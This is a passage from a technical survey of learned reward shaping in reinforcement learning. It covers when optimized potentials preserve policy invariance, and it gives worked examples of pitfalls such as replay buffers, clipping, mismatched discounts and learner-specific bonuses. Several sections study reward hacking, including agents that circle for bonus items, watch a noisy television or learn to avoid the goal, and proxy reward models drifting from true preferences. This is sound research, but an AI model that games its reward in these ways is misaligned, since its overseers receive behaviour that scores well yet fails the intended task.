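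Other recent methods give the second agent a narrower job. In *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a teacher agent chooses weights between 0 and 1 for several auxiliary rewards that a designer has supplied for a robot. The teacher adjusts the weights as the robot's abilities change, so it can reduce the reward for an early skill once the robot has mastered that skill. According to Bahrpeyma, the method improved on manually designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle. Unlike BiPaRS, the teacher can't reverse a designer's reward, because the weights can't be negative, but limiting the weights doesn't preserve the optimal policies.

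*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) uses a clearer measure of whether the shaper has helped, which is the success rate on validation tasks of a policy trained on the shaper's reward. The shaper is an agent called the proposer, which writes a complete reward program, such as an arithmetic expression that combines simple measurements. The proposer receives the policy's success rate as its own reward and learns by policy gradient to write programs that train better policies.

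Here each program from the proposer sets the reward for a whole training run, so the result reflects the program's effect on the learner. ROSA and ReLara lack this direct connection. The proposer needs no derivative through the learner, but each program can be scored only after a policy has trained on it, which again requires much of the computation of evolutionary search. The learner also trains entirely on the program's output, with no fixed term for the true reward. If the validation score misses some part of the task, nothing else in the method trains the proposer to reward it.

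## When an optimized potential keeps the guarantee

A reward-shaping method can preserve policy invariance by optimizing only the potential Φ and keeping the shaping term in the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). But the classic theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed, that shaping and learning use the same discount factor, and that the learner receives the shaped reward unaltered. Optimizing the potential violates the first assumption, and ordinary training code can easily violate the others.

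### A potential that changes during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change at any time, as long as the shaping uses each state's potential from the moment the learner visited it. If the learner reaches s at time t and s′ at time t′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t).

The potential added when the learner enters a state is exactly what is subtracted when it leaves, so the sum telescopes as before and only the starting potential remains. This holds however the shaper chose the potential values, which is also why ROSA's shaper can take any actions.

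The code has to store the potential a state had when the learner arrived. Suppose the potential measures novelty, and the learner's visit lowers a state's potential from 5 to 2. If the code stores the 5, the learner gains 5 on arrival and loses 5 on departure, before discounting. If the code recomputes the potential at departure, the learner loses only 2 and keeps 3. It can then collect extra reward by seeking out states whose potential is about to fall.

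Updates between episodes avoid this problem because each episode uses one potential throughout. For updates within an episode, the code only needs to store the current state's potential as computed when the agent arrived there. Canonaco and colleagues point out that Grześ's rule of setting the potential to zero when time runs out also makes the potential change over time.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward code written by language models, warns that the theorem does not cover arbitrary bonuses that change over time. For example, a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route is best, even though the agent can't collect it repeatedly. A safe version would raise the potential from 0 to 1 at the milestone and return it to 0 at the end of the episode. With γ = 0.99, the agent then receives 0.99 at the milestone, loses 0.01 on each later step and loses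 1 on the last step. These amounts sum to zero after discounting.

Devlin and Kudenko tested their theorem with potentials that never converged. A Q-learning agent had to cross a maze in which the shortest route took 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. In the other, the random potential was between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which on average encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping.

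The result contradicted an earlier view that a learner cannot converge until its potential does. However, the random potentials had fixed averages (25 in every state in the first version, half the distance to the goal in the second), so the agents in effect trained with a fixed potential plus noise. The maze experiment did not test the harder case of a learned potential that drifts steadily in one direction.

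When several agents learn together, the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko used a game with a safe outcome worth 5 and a risky stage where two agents earned 10 for matching actions and −10 for a mismatch. Without shaping, the agents learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. With random potentials, they learned it more often, and no agents settled on a mismatch. A potential can therefore permanently improve the outcome for a group of learners, though not for a single learner that solves its task exactly.

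### What a change does to the critic

The theorem concerns returns, and the learner's value estimates still have to adjust after each change in the potential. For tabular Q-learning where Φ changes between episodes, Wiewiora's cancellation shows that raising Φ(s) by some amount has the same effect as adding that amount to every Q-value for s in a learner without shaping.

Suppose two actions in a state are worth 5 and 4, the state's potential is 0, and the learner's estimates are correct. If the potential rises to 10, the correct values become −5 and −6, so the old estimates are 10 too high. Trying one action lowers its estimate and makes the other look better, so the learner keeps switching between them as both estimates fall.

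If the potential later returns to 0, the estimates of −5 and −6 are too low. With a learning rate of 0.5, trying the worse action once to explore raises its estimate from −6 to −1. A greedy learner then keeps choosing that action, and its estimate approaches 4. The better action needs four exploratory tries before its estimate is the higher one again. A falling potential can therefore keep the learner choosing a worse action for some time, while a rising one encourages it to retry the actions in a state.

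The programmer could prevent both effects by subtracting each change in Φ(s) from all the Q-values for s, but the learner would then behave exactly as if the potential had never changed. In this tabular case, a changing potential influences behaviour only through estimates that have not yet adjusted to the change.

Deep Q-learning adds another delay because it usually values the next state with an older copy of the network, called the target network. When the potential changes, this copy still reflects the old one. If γ is 0.9 and a state's potential has just risen by 1, moving there looks 0.9 better than it should. This error can be useful guidance, and it disappears once the network and its copy have adjusted. If the shaper raised the same potential by 1 before every refresh of the copy, the error would persist, although a bounded potential can't rise forever.

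*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that invariance carries over to actor-critic methods if the critic uses the shaped reward consistently, both in training and in its targets. This consistency trains the critic toward the right values, but the critic may never reach them if the potential keeps changing quickly.

### Old rewards in a replay buffer

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms, including DQN and soft actor-critic, store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If the buffer stores shaped rewards, it soon contains rewards computed from many potentials.

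Suppose a state has two actions that both end the episode, with true rewards of 1 and 0.5. Suppose also that the state's potential is 0 when the learner tries the worse action and 1 when it tries the better one.

| Action | True reward | Potential when tried | Stored shaped reward | Reward recomputed with potential 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

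Both stored rewards were correct in their own episodes, so Devlin and Kudenko's theorem applies to both. But a critic whose only inputs are the state and action will compare 0 with 0.5 and rank the worse action higher. Recomputing both rewards with the current potential restores the right order. This requires the buffer to store the true reward separately from the shaping reward.

Bahrpeyma warns against using the new potential for s′ but the old one for s, because the terms then no longer cancel and the theorem doesn't apply in either its fixed-potential or changing-potential version. Multi-step returns need the same care because they can mix potentials from different updates.

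In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a vision-language model compares pairs of images by how close they are to a goal, and a network learns a potential from these comparisons. After each round of training, the method uses the new potential to recompute every shaping reward stored in the buffer. Zou and colleagues likewise use the current potential when they adapt it to a new task.

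Recomputing keeps the critic's learning problem consistent until the next update, when the problem changes and the critic must refit. Bahrpeyma suggests either updating the potential only at intervals and clearing the buffer each time, which wastes data, or limiting how fast the potential changes. He found no controlled comparison of these options. PPO and other methods that train only on fresh experience avoid the buffer problem, but their critics must still adapt to the changing potential.

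### Two discount factors

The discount factor in the shaping reward has to be the one the learner uses. If the learner uses γ but the shaping uses γ′, then

γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′).

The last term directly rewards the agent for being in a state with a high potential. With γ′ = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that stays where Φ = 10 gets an extra 0.1 per step. If it stays forever, the discounted total is 0.1/0.01 = 10, far more than a goal reward of 1. Jeon and colleagues' humanoid experiments included a term like this, and ROSA's published algorithm has one with the opposite sign.

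A task's official score may use a different discount factor from the learner, which makes it easy to choose the wrong one for the shaping. In a Mountain Car experiment in *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) reported the plain sum of rewards, which amounts to a discount factor of 1. Their PPO learner used 0.99, so they correctly used 0.99 for the shaping too. A shaper that tunes the learner's discount factor, as BARFI does, would have to change the shaping's discount factor to match.

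The extra term depends on the level of the potential, so adding a constant to Φ is no longer harmless, even in an endless task. With the same two factors, lowering every potential by 10 would remove the extra reward in a state where Φ was 10 and create a penalty of 0.1 per step in a state where Φ was 0.

### Weights, normalization and clipping

Multiplying the whole shaping reward by a constant c preserves the guarantee, because the result is the shaping reward for the potential cΦ. Weights that vary between states may not preserve it, even if the reward they multiply is potential-based.

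Take a loop between two states with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B has a shaping reward of 0.9, and moving back has −1. The discounted total for the round trip is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Now give moves from A a weight of 1 and moves from B a weight of 0.5. The round trip earns

0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.45.

Repeating the loop forever earns 0.45/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, so an agent earns more by circling than by reaching a goal worth 1. The weights that Hu and colleagues learn in BiPaRS can create such loops.

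The shaper can avoid the problem by putting the weight inside the potential, replacing Φ(s) with z(s)Φ(s). B then has a potential of 0.5, and the round trip earns 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. A weight that fades during training can cause the same problem. It can change between episodes without harm, but if it falls from 1 to 0.5 between the outward and return moves, the agent again keeps 0.45 unless the weight is inside the potential.

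*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that if a potential depends on the action, like the CartPole hints in BARFI's experiments, the agent must add it back to its Q-values when it chooses an action. This correction can fail if the potential changes before the critic has refitted. For example, if two actions are worth 5 and 4 and have potentials of 3 and 0, their shaped values are 2 and 4. If the shaper then sets both potentials to 0, adding them back does nothing, and the agent picks the action worth 4.

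Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting any reward into a learned potential over states, actions and time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. They replaced it with a method that gradually reduces the shaping, so that it no longer changes the optimal policy by the end of training.

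Normalization can act as a changing weight. Dividing every reward by a fixed number is harmless, but many programs divide by a running estimate of the rewards' spread. If the estimate doubles between the outward and return moves, it has the same effect as the weights of 1 and 0.5, and it also changes the weight of the true reward. The error is probably small once the estimate has settled. For learners that train only on fresh experience, holding the estimate fixed during each episode would remove the error. Bahrpeyma is concerned that normalizing the combined reward can alter the balance between its two parts, and suggests monitoring them separately.

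Subtracting the average reward is riskier in tasks that end. If the true reward is −1 for every step, subtracting its average leaves zero, so finishing quickly no longer improves the agent's return.

Clipping rewards can break the guarantee even with a fixed potential. Programs for Atari games often clip each reward to between −1 and 1. For example, a loop might pass through four states with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, again with γ = 0.9.

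| Move | Shaping reward | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 to 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Discounted total | 0 | 1.46 |

The agent receives the full reward for three small steps up but only a third of the penalty for the drop, so repeating the loop forever earns about 4.24. This is the bicycle problem again, though the potential would have prevented it if the program had not changed the rewards.

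One remedy is to clip the true reward before adding the shaping reward. Another is to limit the potential. The vision-language method keeps its potential between 0 and 0.9 and sets it to zero in terminal states, and the reward at the goal is 1. Its shaped rewards therefore stay between −0.9 and 1, so clipping at −1 and 1 would not change them. The limit also keeps the shaped reward for entering the goal positive, which gives the agent an immediate incentive to enter it.

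### Potentials that depend on training history

A potential learned during training depends on what the learner has done so far. In the return of a single episode, the cancellation still works for any sequence of potential values, as long as the values are stored and the terminal potential is zero. Bahrpeyma argues that invariance in the original task does not follow if the potential depends on the learner's internal state, such as its value estimates. This is too cautious for single-episode returns, but it does apply to a critic whose input leaves out the history, as the replay example showed, and to learners whose score covers more than one episode.

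For example, suppose a learner has two one-step episodes, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The shaper uses the reward from the first episode, r₁, as the potential of the starting state in the second. All other potentials are zero, and there is no discounting. The second episode then has a shaped return of r₂ − r₁. By that point r₁ is fixed, so the best action is unchanged. Over both episodes, however, the total is

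r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) = r₂.

A learner judged on this total has no incentive to do well in the first episode. This problem arises when someone optimizes a whole learning algorithm for its lifetime performance. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unaffected because it maximizes each episode's return separately.

Lidayan and colleagues model such an algorithm as a policy in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). Each BAMDP state contains the current state of the task and everything the agent has observed. The agent knows only how likely it is to be facing each task. An optimal policy in the BAMDP is the best way to learn and act over the agent's whole lifetime.

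In their illustration, a caterpillar can eat at a weed for a reward of 21 per step. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush has food worth 150 per step, and otherwise it is empty. Each trip between the plants gives a reward of −5. With γ = 0.95, staying at the weed is worth 420. Checking the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth about 600 on average. A learner that ignores its ability to change plans values a move to the bush at only 280, so it stays at the weed and never learns whether the bush has food.

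A BAMDP potential-based shaping function, or BAMPF, assigns a potential φ to the whole history h:

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁).

In the two-episode example, the learner would receive r₁ when the history first acquired that potential and lose it in the second episode, so the total would again be r₁ + r₂.

Lidayan and colleagues proved that a BAMPF preserves the optimal learning algorithms, meaning those with the highest average true return over their lifetimes. They also proved that no other form of added reward guarantees this for every distribution of tasks. Near-optimal algorithms stay within the same margin of optimal. An optimal algorithm may still miss the best policy in some tasks, because exploring enough to find it may lose more return than it gains.

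Here the shaping reward acts on the outer level. A meta-learner trains the learning algorithm on the shaped lifetime return, while the algorithm receives only true rewards. In most learned shaping methods, by contrast, the inner learner receives the extra reward.

Lidayan and colleagues first tested an agent on two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent had ten pulls to work out which was which before a new pair replaced them. Without shaping, the meta-learner at first produced agents that tried both arms too often. The researchers therefore set the potential to the number of pulls of whichever arm had paid first. They set it to zero after the last pull because otherwise, with their discount factor of 0.8, as much as 1.07 of discounted potential would have remained in the return.

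Over ten runs, the BAMPF helped the meta-learner reduce its mistakes sooner and still reach the optimal strategy. Agents given the same count directly as a reward stuck with the first winning arm and never became optimal. This is partly because an agent that wins on the first pull and never switches collects a discounted total of about 17 from the count, while the true reward can give at most about 4.5. An agent that pulls the arms at random gets its first win from the worse arm in about one lifetime in ten.

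### Why ordinary learning needs a bounded, rising potential

An ordinary learner maximizes the return of one episode at a time, and a history usually continues after the episode ends. If the episode starts at training step t and lasts N steps, then

shaped return = true return − φ(hₜ) + γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ).

The last potential can favour a worse policy, just as a non-zero terminal potential can in an ordinary task.

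Setting it to zero would solve this, but would also take back any reward for gathering information. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses a correction on the last step to restore the guarantee for exploration bonuses. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. The correction can also become very large. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the start of a 500-step episode requires a penalty of about 150 on the last step.

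Lidayan and colleagues instead require φ to be bounded and never to fall during training. If φ lies between 0 and 1, for example, it can rise by 0.01 or more in at most 100 episodes. After the last of these, the bonus for raising φ is less than 0.01 per episode. They prove that a policy that maximizes the shaped return will eventually come within any given margin of the best true return.

Both conditions are necessary for this argument. If φ is the latest prediction error, it can fall and rise again, and an agent can gain extra reward in every episode by finishing in front of a television that shows random images. If φ counts the different images seen, it never falls, but a television with an endless supply of new images would let it rise forever.

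The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. Its proof also covers only policies that the learner uses. If a learner stops exploring early, φ may stop rising while an untried policy could still collect a large bonus. The best policy for the shaped reward may then be a poor one for the task.

A task with 100 levers shows how the bonus disappears. One lever pays 10, the others pay nothing, and φ is the number of different levers tried. With γ = 0.9 and n levers already tried, a new lever has a shaping reward of 0.9 − 0.1n and a familiar one has −0.1n, so the new lever's is always 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried all 100, every lever has the same shaping reward of −10, which cannot affect its choice. In 32 runs, DQN with this potential tried more levers on average than without it and still converged on the correct one. With a bonus for varied choices instead, it kept switching between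 the correct lever and others.

The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. Otherwise γᴺφ is larger in shorter episodes, even after φ has stopped changing. With φ = 5 and γ = 0.99, it is 1.83 for an episode of 100 steps and 0.67 for one of 200. Lidayan and colleagues multiply the last potential by γ once for each step the episode falls short of the maximum length. If the maximum is 200 steps, both values become 0.67.

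They used this correction in Mountain Car, where the true reward is −1 per step and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The car has to climb the opposite slope to gain momentum, so its distance from the bottom of the valley is a natural measure of progress. They tried three ways of using it, with ten PPO runs for each.

When rewarded directly for its current distance, the car climbed further up the slopes early in training but eventually learned to avoid the goal. With Lidayan and colleagues' scaling factor of 4, an average distance above 0.25 outweighs the step penalty, so the car can increase its total reward by making the episode last longer. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential kept the right objective but did not help learning. They suggest this is because the car loses shaping reward whenever it rolls back down.

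The BAMPF's potential was the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed to move halfway to each new maximum. This potential does not fall when the car rolls back. The agent explored further and learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping, and it did not learn to avoid the goal.

Few learned signals rise steadily, but Lidayan and colleagues show how to split one into two safe parts. Their example was a world of eight states, with a reward at the far end and a noisy television near the start. With a scaling factor of 4, the prediction-error bonus for watching the television averaged 1 per step. At that scaling factor or above, a Q-learning agent reliably learned to watch the television and ignored the true reward.

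The researchers replaced the bonus with an ordinary potential for unfamiliar states and a BAMPF for the prediction model's best accuracy so far. Across 20 runs, the agent learned to reach the reward sooner than without shaping and did not get stuck at the television. They recommend keeping the state potential fixed during each episode and updating it only between batches of training. A shaper could then lower a potential that was too high, which it could not do if the potential were only allowed to rise. The researchers designed the potentials in these experiments by hand, so it is still unclear how well an optimizer would do under the same restrictions.

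## When an optimized shaper changes the objective

Most learned shaping rewards are not potential-based, so they can change which policies are best. Their developers usually rely instead on scoring the shaper by the true reward. If a shaping reward misleads the learner, the true return falls, and the shaper then changes the shaping reward. Gupta and colleagues defend their method this way, saying that the two-level structure safeguards against a misaligned hint and ensures the learner will not acquire unintended behaviour.

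The defence needs four premises:

1. The outer objective is the true return.
2. The learner responds to a reward as the shaper assumes.
3. The outer search finds a reward close to the best one available.
4. People use the finished reward only with the learner, training length and environment for which the shaper tuned it.

If all four hold, and the shaper is free to add nothing, the learner should do at least as well as it would without shaping. This applies only to one kind of training run. The four conditions do not make the shaped task equivalent to the original, so another learner could still find a policy that is better under the shaped reward but not under the true reward.

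### An outer score that is itself a proxy

In language model training, the outer score is often a reward model's estimate of what people prefer. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, started from a reward model that gives each complete response one score. They spread this score over the response's tokens in proportion to how much each token seemed to contribute. They estimated that contribution with two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, and with the reward model's attention weights. An optimizer chose how much to rely on each estimate and how much of the score to leave on the last token. It judged each choice by the reward model's average score on validation prompts.

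The shares add up to 1 and there is no discounting, so every response keeps its original total reward, and the reward model's ranking of policies doesn't change. That doesn't help if the reward model is wrong, because an invariance theorem only guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking under whatever reward the designer treats as true.

Koo and colleagues also compared the trained models with their starting model, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. These are some of their results on UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by AI:

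| Reward used in training | Reward model's score | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score on the last token | 4.35 | 57.6% | 7.17 |
| Optimized mix with SHAP and attention | 4.48 | 51.1% | 7.71 |
| Optimized mix with SHAP and LIME | 4.51 | 64.8% | 7.61 |

The mix with SHAP and attention raised the optimizer's target score but lowered the win rate by 6.6 points. It did better than the original reward on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, so the two outside measures give conflicting evidence on whether the model got worse. Some of the drop may be noise, since another win rate in the same paper has a margin of error of about 4 points.

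The outer score, which comes from the reward model, tracked the judge's preferences fairly well on HH-RLHF but not on UltraFeedback. Its correlation with the win rate is 0.56 on HH-RLHF and about −0.02 across the ten models trained on UltraFeedback.

Defenders can rightly reply that a game or simulator supplies the true reward when its reward defines the task, but a designer's official reward can also be a proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes a racing game in which the boat went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. A shaper scored on that game's points would have helped the boat circle more efficiently.

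### A learner that responds differently

Calculating a shaper's gradient requires a model of the learner. Some methods model only a few of the learner's updates, which produces the short-horizon bias described earlier. Gupta and colleagues assume that the learner converges to a fixed point for every reward the shaper might produce.

Even if the learner converges, the shaper's predicted return can be wrong when more than one policy maximizes the shaped reward. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 3 and 1, and shaping adds 2 to the worse one, so both have a shaped reward of 3. If the shaper is optimized on the assumption that the learner will choose the better action, the predicted true return is 3, but a learner that picks between them uniformly at random averages 2.

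Evolutionary methods such as GERS measure what the learner does instead of modeling it. This works if each measurement resembles the training run in which the reward will be used. To save computation, Koo and colleagues gave each candidate set of reward weights only 80 training samples and started training from the best checkpoint so far. A later candidate could therefore score well because earlier ones had already improved the model. The search partly measured which reward weights suited a half-trained model, but the final run used the chosen weights for full training.

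### A search that stops short

Gupta and colleagues point out that their shaper can always set a bad hint's weight to zero. This proves that a harmless reward exists, but not that the search will find it.

The experiments of Koo and colleagues incidentally test this. An optimizer that can use all three estimates can reproduce any smaller mix by giving the others no weight, and it can recover the original reward by leaving the whole score on the last token. Its best achievable score therefore cannot be lower than the best achievable with either of those. On HH-RLHF, however, the search with all three estimates reached 5.74 on the measure it was meant to maximize, compared with 5.94 for the original reward and 6.58 for the mix of SHAP and LIME.

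Koo and colleagues suspect that the search settled too early in a poor region, since they allowed 25 trials regardless of the number of weights. GERS's search also failed to converge, and in the BiPaRS tests some learners did worse with random hints than with none.

A simple check for this failure is to train the same learner without shaping, using the same budget and new random seeds, and keep the shaping only if it gives a higher true return. The check requires extra training runs and cannot detect a fault in the score itself.

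### A bonus tuned for a short-sighted learner

A shaper can satisfy the first three premises by compensating for a flaw in its learner. The resulting reward may harm a learner without that flaw.

Suppose each episode contains one offer, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait two steps for a reward of 2 if the offer is good and 0.4 if it is bad. With the task's discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 for a good offer and 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.324 for a bad one, so the agent should wait only when the offer is good.

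A short-sighted learner with a discount factor of 0.5 values waiting at 0.5 when the offer is good and 0.1 when it is bad, so it always takes the reward of 1 instead. The shaper can add a single bonus, given as soon as the agent decides to wait. A bonus of 0.8 raises its estimates to 1.3 and 0.9, so the learner now correctly waits when the offer is good and takes the 1 when it is bad.

A better learner uses the correct discount factor and doesn't need the bonus. With the bonus, it values waiting for a bad offer at 0.324 + 0.8 = 1.124, so it waits every time.

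| Learner | Bonus | Choice in a good offer | Choice in a bad offer | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | None | Take 1 | Take 1 | 1.000 |
| Short-sighted | 0.8 | Wait | Take 1 | 1.310 |
| Better | None | Wait | Take 1 | 1.310 |
| Better | 0.8 | Wait | Wait | 0.972 |

The better learner does worse than even the short-sighted learner does without a bonus. No one could have predicted this from the shaper's score, because every bonus between 0.5 and 0.9 gives the short-sighted learner a perfect result. Of these, only bonuses below 0.676 are safe for the better learner.

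Gupta and colleagues proved that a learned reward can offset an algorithm's bias, which makes this kind of failure possible. The published transfers have gone well. The reward learned by Zheng and colleagues also helped Q-learning agents, and new learners benefited from saved BiPaRS weights. But neither test used a new learner that was free of a flaw the reward had compensated for. So far, the evidence that a learned reward can harm a better learner is only theoretical.

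Related work gives some reason for caution. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that some rewards learned from preferences while a policy trained alongside them failed to train new policies from scratch. Skalse and colleagues also cite a case in which better optimization led a simulated HalfCheetah robot to discover cartwheeling, which so far exceeded earlier performance that it broke the simulator. A reward that has been safe with weak learners may never have been tested with a policy like that.

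Defenders can respond by tuning the reward on several learners. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a similar approach to judging rewards that people had chosen, with three algorithms each trained on 18 combinations of settings and ten seeds per combination, or 540 runs per reward. In the example above, adding the better learner to the outer score would be enough to favour a bonus of 0.6 over one of 0.8, but it would not protect a third learner with a different weakness.

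### Longer training and new environments

A shaper that scores its learner after a million steps gets no information about the learner's performance after ten million. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how further optimization can make a useful reward harmful. In small artificial tasks, they mixed a random true reward with another random reward to make a proxy, then optimized the proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and later fell.

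One geometric explanation for why optimizing a proxy can eventually hurt the true reward starts from how return is calculated. A policy's return is the reward for each state-action pair multiplied by the policy's discounted visit frequency, summed over all pairs. The possible visit frequencies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Early optimization tends to improve both the proxy and the true reward. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to change direction, and it may then move along the face towards a corner that is best for the proxy but poor for the true reward.

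No shaper chose these proxies, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often learned shaping rewards fail this way. A shaper rejects rewards that have already become harmful when it scores them, but it may accept one whose benefit peaks at that moment. The concern that such a reward, once frozen, could become harmful with longer training is again theoretical.

The evidence about new environments is more direct. The potential that Hua and colleagues learned had a false peak on a new hallway map. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives a clearer example from a reward model that was not a shaper. In its training environment, the model rewarded an agent for reaching a goal block. When the researchers added a second block, the model's output for reaching one of them was close to 0 instead of 1, and with many blocks it was strongly negative. The model had apparently learned to process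 the image in a way that worked only with a single goal.

### Intended changes and reward hacking

Some methods change the learner's objective on purpose. The optimal reward problem tailors the reward to a limited agent, GERS gives up return in the training environment to gain return elsewhere, and the learned reward of Zheng and colleagues can favour an inferior object to encourage exploration. In each case, the outer objective explicitly includes the benefit. Changes are more worrying when the designer does not notice them, perhaps because a paper says that the shaping preserves the optimal policy.

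Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in a way that covers both. Writing J for the true return and J′ for the shaped return, the two rewards are hackable if there are policies π₁ and π₂ with

J(π₁) < J(π₂) and J′(π₁) > J′(π₂).

Moving from π₂ to π₁ then raises the shaped return but lowers the true return. This cannot happen when the potential has the proper terminal value, because shaping then shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

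One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Its proxy reward counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot can't choose at random whether to clean each room, this proxy is unhackable, because cleaning one more room that the proxy counts always makes up for missing the kitchen.

This protection fails when policies can be random. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom with probability 0.9 has a lower proxy value, 0.9, but a higher true value, 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that if all random policies are available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them values all policies equally.

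Under this definition, a learned reward is hackable whenever it changes the ranking of policies and still ranks some above others, even if the change is intended or leaves the best policy in place. Hackability means only that failure is possible, since training may never reach the policies whose ranking changed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward. This requirement is easier to satisfy, but it guarantees nothing about a learner that stops at a different policy.

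*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold for reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

A natural baseline for a shaper is the policy that the same learner reaches without shaping. By this standard, the short-sighted learner in the example is not hacking its bonus, because the bonus raises its return from 1 to 1.31, but the better learner is, because its return falls from 1.31 to 0.972. The comparison must use the environment that matters to the designer. Otherwise, it would wrongly count a sacrifice that GERS makes by design as hacking.

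### Adding up the reward around loops

Bahrpeyma recommends testing shaping rewards for profitable cycles. With discounting, a genuine potential gives an n-step loop from state s a total of −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s), so checking whether the total is zero isn't enough. Dividing the total by 1 − γⁿ gives the total for repeating the loop forever. This should be the same for every loop from s, because it equals −Φ(s).

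The earlier loop between states A and B, with weights of 1 and 0.5, fails this test. Its total of 0.45 becomes 2.37 after the division, while staying at A, a one-step loop, gives 0.

The test needs no model of the dynamics and works on recorded episodes, but an agent in a large environment rarely returns to exactly the same state. If a task has no loops, any reward passes the test. For example, a language model's partial response only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state. Chu's shaping term would therefore pass, even though it can change which response scores highest. In tasks without loops, one can instead compare two paths of equal length with the same start and end, if any exist.

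The loop test also does not detect a non-zero potential in a terminal state. A shaper can fail the test without doing harm, because a profitable loop matters only if its shaping reward outweighs the true reward the agent gives up by repeating it.

### Separating the potential part

Canonicalization goes further by removing everything in a reward that a potential could explain. One version begins with any reference policy. Let V_F(s) be the expected discounted total of the shaping reward alone when the agent follows that policy from s. The remainder for an action is

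D(s, a) = average of [F + γV_F(s′)] − V_F(s).

This is the advantage the action would have if the shaping reward were the only reward. Canonicalization removes ordinary potential-based shaping with Φ = −V_F. If all of F is potential-based and the terminal potential is zero, D is zero for every action.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent can also stay where it is and the reference policy always stays. With γ = 0.9, V_F is 0 at A and −0.05/0.1 = −0.5 at B, so the potentials are 0 and 0.5.

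| Move | Learned shaping reward | Potential part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Stay at B | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| B to A | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

The remainder shows that the learned reward is 0.45 too high for each move from A to B. If the code sets V_F to zero at terminal states, the same calculation also reveals any nonzero potential left there, which the loop test cannot detect.

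The split is not unique. With a reference policy that always moves, the remainder is zero for both moves, −0.24 for staying at A and −0.21 for staying at B. Both versions rank policies identically, but the individual numbers depend on the reference policy.

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is a distance between rewards that uses a different canonicalization. It needs no dynamics. It replaces F(s, a, s′) with

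F(s, a, s′) + average of [γF(s′, A, S′) − F(s, A, S′) − γF(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions, the same one for S and S′. Any potential cancels. EPIC then measures how closely two canonicalized rewards correlate.

However, many of these random combinations are impossible moves. A neural network's output for them may be meaningless, as the test with extra goal blocks suggests, and two rewards can appear different because of moves that no agent can make.

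STARC metrics take the environment's dynamics into account when comparing two rewards. They canonicalize the rewards, adjust them to a common scale and measure the distance between them. Karwowski and colleagues use a STARC metric based on the angle between the rewards, which is zero only if the rewards rank all policies identically.

For a one-step task, the canonicalization just subtracts the average. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 0 and −1, and the shaped rewards 3, 1 and 2 become 1, −1 and 0. The angle between these two reward vectors is 60 degrees, although the first action is best in both. A positive distance is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the optimum has changed.

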